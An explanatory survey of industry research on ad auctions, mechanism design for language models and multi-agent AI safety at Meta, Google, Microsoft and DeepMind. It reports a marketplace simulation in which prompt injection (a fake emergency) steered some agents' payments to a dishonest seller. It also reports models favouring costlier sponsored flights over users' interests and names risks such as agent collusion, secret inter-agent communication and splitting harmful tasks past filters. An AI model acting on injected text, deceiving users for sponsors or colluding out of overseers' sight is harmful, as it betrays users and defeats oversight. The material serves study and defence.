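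Meta's researchers studied a related problem, how to make an advertiser's budget last. *Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets* (Conitzer, Kroer and colleagues, 2017) analyses a method that several companies used, in which the platform multiplies all of an advertiser's bids by a number between 0 and 1. With a multiplier of 0.5, for example, an advertiser who values one click at $2 and another at $6 bids $1 and $3. Each advertiser's multiplier affects the prices that others pay, so the multipliers form a game. Conitzer and colleagues proved that this game always has an equilibrium, but it may have several with very different revenues, and finding the one with the highest revenue is NP-hard. *Pacing Equilibrium in First-Price Auction Markets* (2018) defines a version of the equilibrium for first-price auctions, in which every advertiser stays within budget and the platform reduces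 no bids unnecessarily.

*Challenges in Online Ad Marketplaces* describes how Meta's Core Data Science team worked with the company's advertising teams. It notes that auction code had grown too large for people to verify by hand, so the team had to use data to check whether honest bidding was still optimal.

### An auction for each token

*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) starts with a space set aside for commercial content. The simplest auction would let the highest bidder write whatever it liked there. But a language model can also write one advertisement for two companies, such as a Hawaiian resort and an airline that flies to Hawaii.

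In Google Research's token auction, each advertiser supplies a language model and a single bid. At each step, every model gives its probabilities for the next token based on the text so far. The auction combines these into one distribution, draws a token from it and adds the token to the text.

It is hard to say how much an advertiser values a given set of probabilities, so Dütting and colleagues assume very little about its preferences. If an advertiser's model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, they assume the advertiser prefers 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.8 and 0.2, because both pairs differ from the model's probabilities in the same direction and the first pair is closer. They don't assume anything about whether it prefers 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2.

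They then require two things of the auction:

- An advertiser pays more if and only if it gets a distribution it likes better.
- If one bid gets an advertiser a better distribution than another bid does, changes in the other advertisers' bids never reverse that order.

"Mechanism Design for Large Language Models" proves that any auction with the paper's two incentive properties is equivalent to a monotone one, in which a higher bid never gives the advertiser a worse output distribution. This rules out some natural ways to combine the advertisers' language models.

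The linear rule, which averages the probabilities in proportion to the bids, is monotone. Suppose the next token will be "Alpha", the airline's name, or "Beta", the resort's. The airline bids $2 and the resort $1:

| | Alpha | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Airline's model | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Resort's model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Combined, (2 × airline + 1 × resort) / 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

To set the airline's price, the auction draws a random number between 0 and 1 and prints "Alpha" if the number is below 0.6. If the airline had bid nothing, "Alpha" would have had a probability of 0.2. There are therefore three cases:

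- If the number is 0.1, "Alpha" would have appeared anyway, so the airline pays nothing.
- If the number is 0.5, "Alpha" appears only because of the airline's bid. A bid of $1 would have raised the probability to 0.5, so the airline pays $1.
- If the number is 0.7, "Beta" appears and the airline pays nothing.

This is the counterpart of a second-price auction, because the airline pays the lowest bid that would have changed the token. It pays about 26 cents for this token on average. If the airline values each percentage point of probability for "Alpha", up to 80%, at 2 cents, its best bid is its honest bid of $2.

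However, this reasoning applies only to the bid, not to the model. An airline that trained its model to choose "Alpha" every time would raise the combined probability to 73%, closer to the 80% it really wants. The airline would gain about 27 cents in value, while its average payment would rise by only 9 cents. Dütting and colleagues assume that the auctioneer knows the advertisers' true models. They think it's implausible that an advertiser could benefit from misreporting individual token probabilities, since it cares about the finished text. That may be true of subtle changes, but an advertiser could easily think to exaggerate by repeating its brand name.

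The other natural rule averages the logarithms of the probabilities, much as Nash-MD mixes two models. It is more closely connected to alignment. If each advertiser trains the same base model on its own reward with the same KL penalty, each resulting model follows the piKL formula, with the base model as the reference. Averaging the logarithms therefore gives the same model as training the base model once on the bid-weighted average of the rewards.

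But this rule is not monotone. Suppose two advertisers want probabilities of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) for three tokens. With equal bids, the rule gives (5/9, 2/9, 2/9). Both wanted 0.5 for the first token, so an advertiser who raises its bid from zero moves that probability away from its own target.

Dütting and colleagues tried both rules on a custom version of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, with a different prompt for each advertiser. With the linear rule, both companies appeared in the text when the airline's bid was between 40% and 75% of the total. With the logarithmic rule, both appeared only at 45% and 50%. When two hotels competed, the text usually named only one, but near equal bids, the text generated with the linear rule named hotels that didn't exist, "Gamma Resort" and "Beta Hotel". The ads also contained invented offers, including 20% off all flights and a week's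 stay for $1,000, although the prompts mentioned no prices. The researchers showed one ad per setting and did not test whether readers liked or believed the ads.

Another obstacle is that bidding on every token takes more communication than bidding on the finished text, as *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) points out. With the linear rule, the auction can generate each token by running one model, chosen at random in proportion to the bids, but it still needs every model's probabilities to calculate the payments.

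### Auctions for AI-generated answers

In Google's later papers, advertisements appear in or around an answer, instead of advertisers influencing every word. In *Position Auctions in AI-Generated Content* (Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2025), advertisers compete for places within the text. An advertisement for dog food may do well after a sentence on nutrition and badly after one on vet visits, so the platform estimates a click rate for every combination of advertisement and place. It can't just give the best place to the highest bidder, because another arrangement may be worth more in total.

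Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang (2025), in *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them*, consider selling the follow-up questions that a chatbot suggests. A user asks about running shoes, and the platform doesn't know whether the user runs on trails or roads, or how experienced they are. One advertiser sells professional trail shoes and another sells road shoes for beginners. In their example, the expected value to the advertiser who gets the ad slot depends on the suggestion:

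| Suggestion shown to the user | Expected value |
|---|---|
| None | $15.00 |
| "I am an experienced trail runner" | $20.25 |
| "I am looking for trail running shoes" | $24.00 |

A single VCG auction for both the suggestion and the advertisement chooses the last option and makes honest bidding optimal. Two separate auctions would be simpler to build, but Bhawalkar and colleagues prove the result can be arbitrarily worse. They warn that letting advertisers steer a conversation requires "utmost care", and say they make no claims about their employers' plans. Most popular search engines have policies against letting commercial interests influence the searches they suggest.

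In *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026), advertisers bid to change the activity of neurons associated with their brands. The technique comes from interpretability research, the study of models' inner workings.

In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) found no publicly documented product that auctions insertions into generated text. As of May 2026, ChatGPT showed labelled advertisements below its answers, chosen by a second-price auction that also weighed relevance. Google used its existing auctions to place advertisements from existing campaigns in and around its AI Overviews. Anthropic had promised to keep Claude free of advertisements.

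Google has a strong reason to go further. Growth in its search revenue slowed for a second quarter in a row, which the company partly attributed to lower revenue from AI Mode, its conversational search (Southern, 2026, *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*). In October it announced labelled advertisements in AI Mode in ten more countries and, in the United States, after follow-up questions (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). By November they had appeared as late as the fourth follow-up question (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question*). These advertisements are close to the setting of the sponsored-questions paper, but there is no public evidence that Google sells the questions themselves.

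### Several masters, and the user

Alignment researchers also need ways for one model to serve people who disagree. Dütting and colleagues compare their auction with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which assumes that raters report their preferences honestly. Token auctions at least address the possibility that participants will exaggerate to get their way. Monotonicity would be a reasonable requirement if the participants were groups of citizens with equal weights instead of companies with bids, since giving a group more weight shouldn't produce a result it likes less. But the second-price rule wouldn't keep those groups honest without charging them.

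The auction gives influence to whoever pays most, and users cannot bid. Balseiro and colleagues define welfare as the platform's revenue plus the advertisers' gains, so users affect it only through their clicks. A misleading advertisement that attracts more clicks would score higher on this measure.

A mild commercial instruction can already lead language models to recommend options that serve a sponsor better than the user. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) told 23 models to help users book flights and suggested that they favour certain sponsoring airlines. When a sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as an alternative, 18 of the models recommended it more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. The experiment used a prompt rather than an auction to promote sponsors, and newer models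 may behave differently.

Token auctions could make such influence harder to notice. Qiu and Mei classify them as a way to frame content, which users can't easily discount because no particular sentence is the advertisement. This would matter much more if a platform used the method for ordinary answers than it does in the setting Dütting and colleagues chose, where the whole space is commercial and the platform could label all of it.

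Advertising may benefit some users because it can pay for a better free service. In the economic model in *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), some users of plans with full advertising do better than they would under subscriptions alone, while users of plans with partial or no advertising do worse.

Aggarwal and colleagues also describe auction research that includes the cost an advertisement imposes on users. With these costs and automated bidders, a VCG auction can be arbitrarily inefficient, but suitable minimum prices restore an efficiency guarantee. A platform could set such minimums for sponsored text, but it would first have to measure how much a misleading answer harms users who believe it.

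## Microsoft Research's economics and computation group

Microsoft's researchers have studied markets in which both the buyers and the sellers are AI agents. Several of them, including Nicole Immorlica and Brendan Lucier, belong to the economics and computation group, which has laboratories in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and New York City. The group's economists study how people respond to incentives, and its computer scientists study what algorithms can compute or approximate in practice. Microsoft Research says the group has worked on markets including spectrum auctions (sales of radio frequencies), organ transplantation, school choice, online review sites and platforms for casual work.

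### From markets to AI agents

Economists have usually modelled AI as a tool that makes a task cheaper or supplies information. In *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) argue that a language model that gives advice is sometimes better modelled as a player with its own preferences. In their model, the AI's payoff depends on the conversation and the facts, but not on what happens to the user afterwards. Developers similarly train chatbots to give answers that seem helpful at the time. Such a chatbot might dwell on a product's most surprising features, because surprising advice sounds more useful. Immorlica and colleagues construct a case in which the AI says only true things and a rational user still gains nothing from its advice.

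Advice can also lead to more mistakes when the AI and the user want the same thing. In one of their examples, a person must choose between two styles for an email. The right style is worth 5 and the wrong one is worth −10. Thinking carefully always reveals the right style but subtracts 4, for a payoff of 1. Asking an AI that is right 90% of the time subtracts only 1, for an average payoff of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 2.5. The person is better off asking the AI, but one email in ten now has the wrong style.

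In *The Agentic Economy*, Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025) consider agents that also act. Each consumer has an assistant agent, each business has a service agent, and the two negotiate. Someone who wants a new tax preparer, for example, wouldn't have to explain their finances again. Better language models let such agents discuss anything, but companies can still restrict whom the agents deal with. A company with a popular assistant could create a "walled garden" in which the assistant talks only to approved sellers. This might keep out fraud, but it would also give the company power over both sides of the market. An assistant can examine far more sellers than a person can, so Rothschild and colleagues expect human attention to matter less and the algorithm that matches assistants with sellers to matter more.

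### How Magentic Marketplace works

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) tests such a market in a simulation where language models play all the customers' and businesses' agents. The project was a collaboration between Microsoft Research's AI Frontiers lab, where Gagan Bansal works, and economists including Lucier, who were among the core contributors. Saleema Amershi was the principal investigator.

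A purchase has four steps:

1. The customer's agent searches and receives the names and descriptions of businesses.
2. It sends messages to ask about prices, menus or amenities.
3. A business's agent replies, and can send a proposal that lists the items and the price.
4. The customer's agent accepts a proposal by paying for it.

Agents on both sides can also collect new messages. Only customers' agents can search and pay, and only businesses' agents can make proposals.

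The researchers generated two artificial markets, one for Mexican restaurants and one for home-improvement contractors, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities, and an order that lacks any of these is worthless. The customer's utility from a purchase is

U = V × F − P,

where P is the price, F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and V is twice the average price of the desired items. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all purchases.

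Suppose a customer wants empanadas and a fruit drink at a restaurant with outdoor seating. The prices in this example are invented. The two items cost $14 on average, so a suitable order is worth $28. Three restaurants sell both:

| Restaurant | Price | Outdoor seating | Customer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $12 | No | −$12 |
| B | $15 | Yes | $13 |
| C | $13 | Yes | $15 |

The customer's agent should ask all three about seating, wait for their proposals and pay C. If B replies first and the agent pays immediately, the customer loses $2 compared with choosing C. If the agent forgets to ask about seating and pays A, the customer spends $12 on an order that is worth nothing to them.

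Bansal and colleagues compared the agents with simple rules that involve no conversation. These are the rules and their average results in the invented example:

| Rule | Restaurants it might choose | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Random business with the right items | A, B or C | $5.33 |
| Cheapest business with the right items | A | −$12 |
| Random business with the right items and amenities | B or C | $14 |
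| Cheapest business with the right items and amenities | C | $15 |

The last rule gives the highest possible welfare. The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open-weight models.

### More choice, worse purchases

When the agents had to write their own search queries, the commercial models beat the first two rules. When they received the three best matches automatically, the strongest also beat the third rule, and GPT-4.1 came close to the maximum. These agents could evidently find out what they needed by asking, so poor search results were the larger obstacle. One open-weight model, Qwen3-14b, did badly in both conditions. It often stopped before paying or bought from several businesses for no clear reason.

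The researchers then varied how many search results an agent received. Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), the announcement of the project, gives approximate welfare for the restaurant market, where the maximum was about 2,200:

| Model | 3 search results | 100 search results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 |
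| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 |

(The announcement's text gives 1,400 for GPT-5 with 100 results, but its chart shows about 1,100, which fits the 44% fall in the paper.)

Every model did worse with 100 results than with 3, which is surprising because a person could ignore the other 97. Most of the agents contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, and Claude Sonnet 4 often chose ones that didn't sell what the customer wanted. Gemini contacted more than a hundred businesses, and welfare still fell. Bansal and colleagues suspect that irrelevant conversations fill up the model's context (the text it can take into account) and make the first proposal to arrive more likely to be a bad one. A bad first proposal matters because the agents rarely waited for a second.

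### The first offer

The researchers recorded which of three proposals each agent accepted. In the restaurant market, GPT-4o took the first one every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it 93.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 86.7%. The lowest rate was 60%, for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market. The order of the search results mattered much less. The stronger models chose each position about equally often, although the small Qwen3-4b picked the last of three restaurants 57.1% of the time.

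Bansal and colleagues conclude that speed gives a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality, which is probably too precise. The percentages for the proposals are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about fifteen purchases per model, so a single purchase could greatly change the ratio. The businesses in the search-order test were identical. If the researchers used the same businesses to test proposals, the customer lost nothing by accepting the first proposal. The agents couldn't have known that, so their failure to wait is still a weakness, but it doesn't show that they would turn down a better offer they had already received.

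If real shopping agents behaved this way, sellers would have a reason to spend money on faster replies instead of better products. The simulation can't show whether sellers would do this, or whether they would learn to collude on prices, because its businesses don't learn from one sale to the next.

### Dishonest sellers

In another experiment, one business put misleading text in its description. Some versions used ordinary sales tricks, such as invented awards, fake reviews or warnings about food poisoning at competing restaurants. Others used prompt injection, which is text disguised as instructions to the model. One injection announced an emergency and told agents not to contact the other restaurants.

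Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted the manipulation almost completely. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted the sales tricks but was somewhat vulnerable to the false emergency. Prompt injection could send every payment to the dishonest business when the model was GPT-4o or one of two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b. Those two open-weight models also paid the business more when it claimed awards or popularity.

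### What may have changed since 2025

The manipulation results probably depend most on which models were tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted attacks that completely fooled GPT-4o, and developers have released much stronger models since. GPT-5 used minimal reasoning in the test with more search results, so its large drop is weak evidence about models that reason at length before buying.

The preference for the first offer may be harder to remove, because it appeared in every model that bought anything. But it also depends on the rules of the marketplace. A platform could hold all proposals for a minute and show them together in random order, which would remove the reward for speed. Bansal and colleagues likewise suggest that the harm from extra search results may come partly from their own design.

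Later studies still treat the order of options as a problem. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that AI shopping agents have a strong primacy bias, meaning they prefer whatever comes first. It measures a marketing cue by the extra price the cue can offset. For example, if an agent is equally likely to choose a plain item for $10 and one with a "best seller" badge for $11, the badge is worth $1. The agents responded to some cues and not others, in a pattern that differed from that of human shoppers. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of agents that make bookings, measures a model's preferences only after establishing that the model doesn't simply take the first proposal. If it did, its choices wouldn't show how it weighs price against quality.

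The economists have also worked on the theory of such markets. *The Evolution of Digital Search* (2026) cites a paper by Lucier, Immorlica and others on how better consumer search affects the equilibrium of a market with AI agents.

Bansal presented the marketplace again in a later talk at the Microsoft Research Forum, also titled *Magentic Marketplace*. The talk repeated the 2025 findings and added no results for newer models.

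### Honest reports from several groups

Microsoft researchers have also applied mechanism design to the training of language models. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a developer who trains one model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities. Two of the six researchers, Siwei Wang and Wei Chen, work at Microsoft Research Asia, not in Immorlica's group. Sun and colleagues presented the paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025.

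Each group reports its size and a reward model of its preferences. The developer then trains the model to maximise the groups' total reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. This gives each group a reason to exaggerate. Suppose one group cares about safety and another about humour, and the developer can choose among three models. The values are invented, and the example leaves out the penalty:

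| Model | Value to safety group | Value to humour group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Balanced | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Funny | 1 | 9 | 10 |

If both groups are honest, the developer chooses the balanced model. But if the safety group claims that the balanced model is worth only 2 to it, the reported totals become 12, 9 and 10, and the developer chooses the cautious one. The safety group gains 2 and the humour group loses 5.

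Sun and colleagues prevent this with a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment that Facebook used for advertising, which charges each participant the value that others lose because it takes part. Without the safety group, the developer would choose the funny model, worth 9 to the humour group. If the safety group is honest, the humour group gets 7, so the safety group pays 2 and has a net value of 8 − 2 = 6. If it lies, the humour group gets only 2, so the safety group pays 7 and has a net value of 10 − 7 = 3. Its net value is always the true total minus 9, so it does best when the developer chooses the model with the highest true total.

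They prove that without payments, a group can gain by misreporting under most circumstances. For example, a group that likes every possible answer at least a little can always gain by understating how much it likes its least favourite. They also tested two simple lies with versions of Llama 2 7B trained for different goals, such as harmlessness and humour. A group that exaggerated its size or its disagreement with the other group got a model it liked better, but with the payments it always did best by reporting honestly.

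Google's token auction assumes that the auctioneer already knows each advertiser's true model, so this research addresses a problem the auction leaves open. But calculating exact payments requires an extra training run without each group, so ten groups require ten extra runs. Reusing saved versions of the model avoids the extra training but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Charging hospitals or company departments is also easier to justify than charging citizens who disagree about how a public AI system should behave. The payments make the reports honest but, like Nash learning, don't correct a sincere preference for flattery.

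### Use at Microsoft

Magentic Marketplace is more closely connected to safety than the group's earlier work on markets. Bansal and colleagues built it partly to find failures before companies let agents spend people's money, and they recommend that people keep control of high-stakes purchases. In the talk, Bansal called the simulation "a general research tool", and Microsoft has published the code for others to use. Microsoft may also use it internally, but the paper, announcement and talk do not report that Microsoft used these tests to decide whether to release an agent or to set the rules of a real marketplace.

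The talk's summary also calls for training agents in "social reasoning". This could make them more careful customers, but it could also make a seller's agent more persuasive.

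## DeepMind's research on cooperation and its turn to multi-agent safety

Eight years before Microsoft built its simulated marketplace, DeepMind was studying the conditions under which self-interested agents cooperate. This early work was closer to social science than to safety research. It later contributed to a research programme on multi-agent safety, for which Google DeepMind and several partners offered up to $10 million in June 2026.

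### Learning how to cooperate

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player cooperates by making a single choice, but in real life cooperation usually takes a long series of actions, which may be hard to learn. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced games with similar incentives in which agents also have to learn how to cooperate or defect.

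They call a game a social dilemma if mutual cooperation pays each player more than mutual defection, more than cooperating alone, and more on average than an even chance of being the exploiter or the exploited. Players must also have a reason to defect. Greed is a reason if defecting against a cooperator pays more than cooperating with one. Fear is a reason if a player whose partner defects does better by defecting too. Three standard games differ in which reason applies:

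| Game | Both cooperate | Cooperate alone | Defect alone | Both defect | Reason to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Greed and fear |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Greed |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Fear |

In Gathering, the first of their longer games, two agents move around a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. Apples grow back after a set time. Each agent also has a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hits earn no reward, but removing the other agent leaves the shooter alone with the apples. The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a removed agent stayed out. After 40 million training steps, agents used the beam more often when apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time.

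In Wolfpack, two agents, the wolves, hunt a third, the prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance of it receives a reward, and the reward is larger if both are within that distance. The wolves hunted together more when the researchers raised the bonus for a joint capture or increased the distance. Sometimes the wolves met first and then hunted as a pair, and sometimes one found the prey and waited for the other.

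Leibo and colleagues checked whether these games were dilemmas by matching agents that had learned peaceful or cooperative play against agents that had learned the opposite, and putting their average scores in a table like the one above. Most of the dilemmas they found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. Two aggressive agents keep removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent with an aggressive partner never gets that time. Wolfpack produced all three kinds of dilemma, depending on the settings.

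Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that agents use the extra capacity to learn the harder behavior in each game. In Gathering, aiming at a moving rival is harder than collecting apples, while in Wolfpack, coordinating with a partner is harder than hunting alone. A table of payoffs can't show this difference, because both games can have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

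Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games. In repeated-game theory, patience usually helps cooperation because a patient player cares about later punishment. These agents didn't reason about punishment, and in Gathering the benefit of removing a rival comes only after a delay, so patience made aggression more attractive.

The networks had only two layers of 32 units each by default, so the results don't show whether a modern language model will cooperate. They are still a good reason not to assume that more capable agents will be more or less cooperative. DeepMind's announcement, *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), suggested using such models to understand the economy, traffic and the environment, but did not mention AI safety.

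### Unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot

The Gathering and Wolfpack experiments examined what agents learn to do, not how well they cope with unfamiliar agents. An agent can do well with the partners it trained with and fail with others, as DORA did in Diplomacy. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built a set of tests for this problem in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*.

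Each test places agents in a game they have trained on, alongside bots they have never met. In Clean Up, for example, agents earn rewards by harvesting berries, but the berries stop growing if nobody cleans the river. Developers can train their agents in this game for as long as they like before the test adds unfamiliar bots, such as one that cleans only if others are cleaning. There are 21 games and more than 80 tests, with 2 to 16 players.

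The tests vary how many of the players are the agents being tested. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car company that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. In "visitor" tests, the trained agents are the minority and may have to fit in with other players' conventions. In "resident" tests, they are the majority, and the test checks whether a few strangers can disrupt them. Another test fills every position with copies of one agent, which exposes agents that rely on others to do part of the work.

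The researchers trained selfish and "prosocial" versions of three learning algorithms. Selfish agents received their own rewards, while prosocial agents shared rewards equally. Overall, the prosocial agents did worse. In versions of the stag hunt and of the game about a couple's evening out, two of the prosocial algorithms did about as well as the selfish ones in training but scored much closer to random play in the tests. These agents had trained only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random.

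These scores count only what the trained agents earn. The bots they met were usually better off with prosocial partners, and Leibo and colleagues suggest measuring this to indicate how agents might affect people. That second measure may be more important for safety, because an agent that exploits everyone it meets could score very well on the main one.

### Social situations in Concordia

*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) introduced Concordia, software that simulates social situations with language models. Its structure comes from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons and Dragons. Unlike Melting Pot's agents, which can't talk, each Concordia agent describes in English what it wants to do. A "Game Master", usually also run by a language model, then decides what happens and describes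 the result.

The Game Master keeps track of everyone's money, so if Alex tries to buy a $500 boat with only $300, it can reject the purchase and inform Alex's agent. Researchers choose which facts it must track. The Game Master also determines what happens when two agents attempt incompatible actions.

An agent's whole history would not fit into the language model's context, so Concordia stores it as memories and retrieves the relevant ones. It then assembles a short description of the agent's character, plans and circumstances, and uses the model to predict what such a person would do. Unlike the agents in Gathering, these agents are not trained to maximise a reward, so they are not guaranteed to approach an equilibrium.

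Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation, sponsored a contest to build cooperative agents in Concordia. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. One of the contest's five kinds of scenario is a labour dispute. If enough workers strike, the boss raises everyone's wages, but each worker would rather keep earning while the others strike. Others involve haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends, and negotiating an alliance between two villages.

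Twenty-five teams entered. They all had to use the same small language model, Gemma 2 9B, so that nobody could win by paying for a better one. They could change only the code around it, such as its memory and instructions. On 14 new scenarios, the average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Only five agents did significantly better than a ready-made "rational agent". Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower on scenarios that the designers had marked in advance as needing skills such as persuasion or negotiation.

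This is weak evidence about current models, because Gemma 2 sometimes failed to produce relevant text at all and today's leading models are far more capable. Overfitting may remain a problem, though. Several teams reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios, so they may have adapted their agents to those scenarios instead of making them better at cooperating in general.

### From cooperation to multi-agent safety

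*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe and seven others, including Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel, proposed making cooperation its own field of AI research. It names four things that cooperation may require: understanding of other agents, communication, commitments (such as the binding contracts in DeepMind's Diplomacy study) and institutions (such as a fine for defection).

The agenda covers cooperation among people as well as machines, and much of it concerns what agents should be able to do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation by Lewis Hammond and others, starts from what could go wrong. It divides failures into three kinds, illustrated here with simple examples:

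| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with compatible goals choose actions that don't fit together | Two self-driving cars each wait for the other |
| Conflict | Agents with opposing goals harm each other | Agents in Gathering fight over scarce apples |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate when others need them to compete or check each other | Sellers' agents all keep their prices high |

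The division is useful because the problems need different remedies. Better communication might solve the first but worsen the third, which is one reason cooperative skill alone doesn't make agents safe. The report also discusses seven risk factors: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security. Emergent agency, in which a group of agents acts as if it had goals or abilities of its own, became central to Google DeepMind's argument later that year.

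### General intelligence as a network

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, question the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, will arrive as a single model. They think it might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

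1. Agents have different strengths, because developers give them different tools and training.
2. For most tasks, a cheap specialist is a better buy than the most capable model.
3. Common protocols let agents built by different companies find each other and pass on work.
4. A large enough network could therefore do almost any task, including many that no member could do alone.

They give the example of a financial report. One agent coordinates the work, a second finds company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyses them. If such arrangements spread, an AGI could emerge without anyone deciding to build one. Testing each agent separately would not be enough, and no developer would be in a position to test the whole system before release. People might not notice immediately that it existed.

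Part of this argument is out of date. Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person more than three hours. The strongest models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a single model needs less help from specialist agents. The argument about cost still holds, and agents can harm one another whether or not their network amounts to an AGI. The case for governing their interactions is therefore stronger than the prediction about how AGI will arrive.

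### Markets as a safety tool

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with each other. The economy's permeability is how much it and the outside world can affect each other. A completely sealed economy would be safe but worthless. Because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, too fast for people to supervise, safeguards must be in place beforehand.

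Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: the design of the market, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The game theory is in the market design. To trade, an agent would need an identity linked to a legally verified owner, as would any agents it created. Each agent would build a reputation, and the market could exclude it for breaking the rules. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if activity surged.

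An agent might also have to deposit a bond before taking on a risky task, and would lose it if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently. Suppose an agent can gain $50 by cheating, which it keeps even if caught, and the overseer catches one cheat in five. Cheating then loses money on average only if the bond exceeds $250, because 0.2 × $250 = $50. If the overseer catches only one in fifty, the bond must exceed $2,500. Bonds therefore depend on good detection, and Tomašev and colleagues note that agents might manipulate an AI judge.

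They would also charge agents for harming others. An agent that fills a shared database with repetitive text makes it slower and less accurate for everyone, so the database could charge a high fee for an entry that is 95% redundant and a low one for new, verifiable information. The fee works like a fine in the prisoner's dilemma, but someone has to measure the harm, and repetition is sometimes useful.

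Competition could undermine these safeguards, because safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, and customers may prefer agents without them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that buyers would pay extra for. They also argue that a market's visible transactions may be easier to regulate than the hidden reasoning of one very capable model. That seems plausible only if agents can't trade somewhere with looser rules. The paper proposes safeguards for a future network and contains no experiments to show how well they would work.

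### The people behind the research

At first, many of the same people worked on cooperation and game theory. Three of the five researchers behind the apple and wolf games, Marc Lanctot, Vinicius Zambaldi and Graepel, also worked on PSRO in the same year. Graepel later worked on Melting Pot. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* had eight authors, and four of them, Yoram Bachrach, Edward Hughes, Kate Larson and Kevin McKee, also co-wrote the game theory team's 2022 survey, which had 27 authors.

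Later work has fewer such links. Five of Melting Pot's ten authors, including Leibo, helped build Concordia, but Lanctot and Graepel did not. *Distributional AGI Safety* has five authors, none of whom worked on PSRO or DeepNash, though one, Simon Osindero, had worked on Concordia. The paper cites the cooperative AI agenda and the report on multi-agent risks. Google DeepMind's safety agenda thus draws more on its game theorists' ideas than on their direct involvement.

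### The 2026 funding call

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced the call for proposals on 11 June. The partners are the Cooperative AI Foundation, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, with support from Google's charitable arm. The call has four priorities, which Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* sets out in detail:

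| Priority | Example of a project |
|---|---|
| Sandboxes and testbeds | Simulate a market of frontier-model agents with realistic tools and memory |
| The science of agent networks | Test whether agents can split up a harmful task so that each part passes a safety filter |
| Agent infrastructure | Find out how to verify an agent's identity when anyone can copy or modify it |
| Oversight and control | Detect secret communication between agents, or trace a failure to the agent that caused it |

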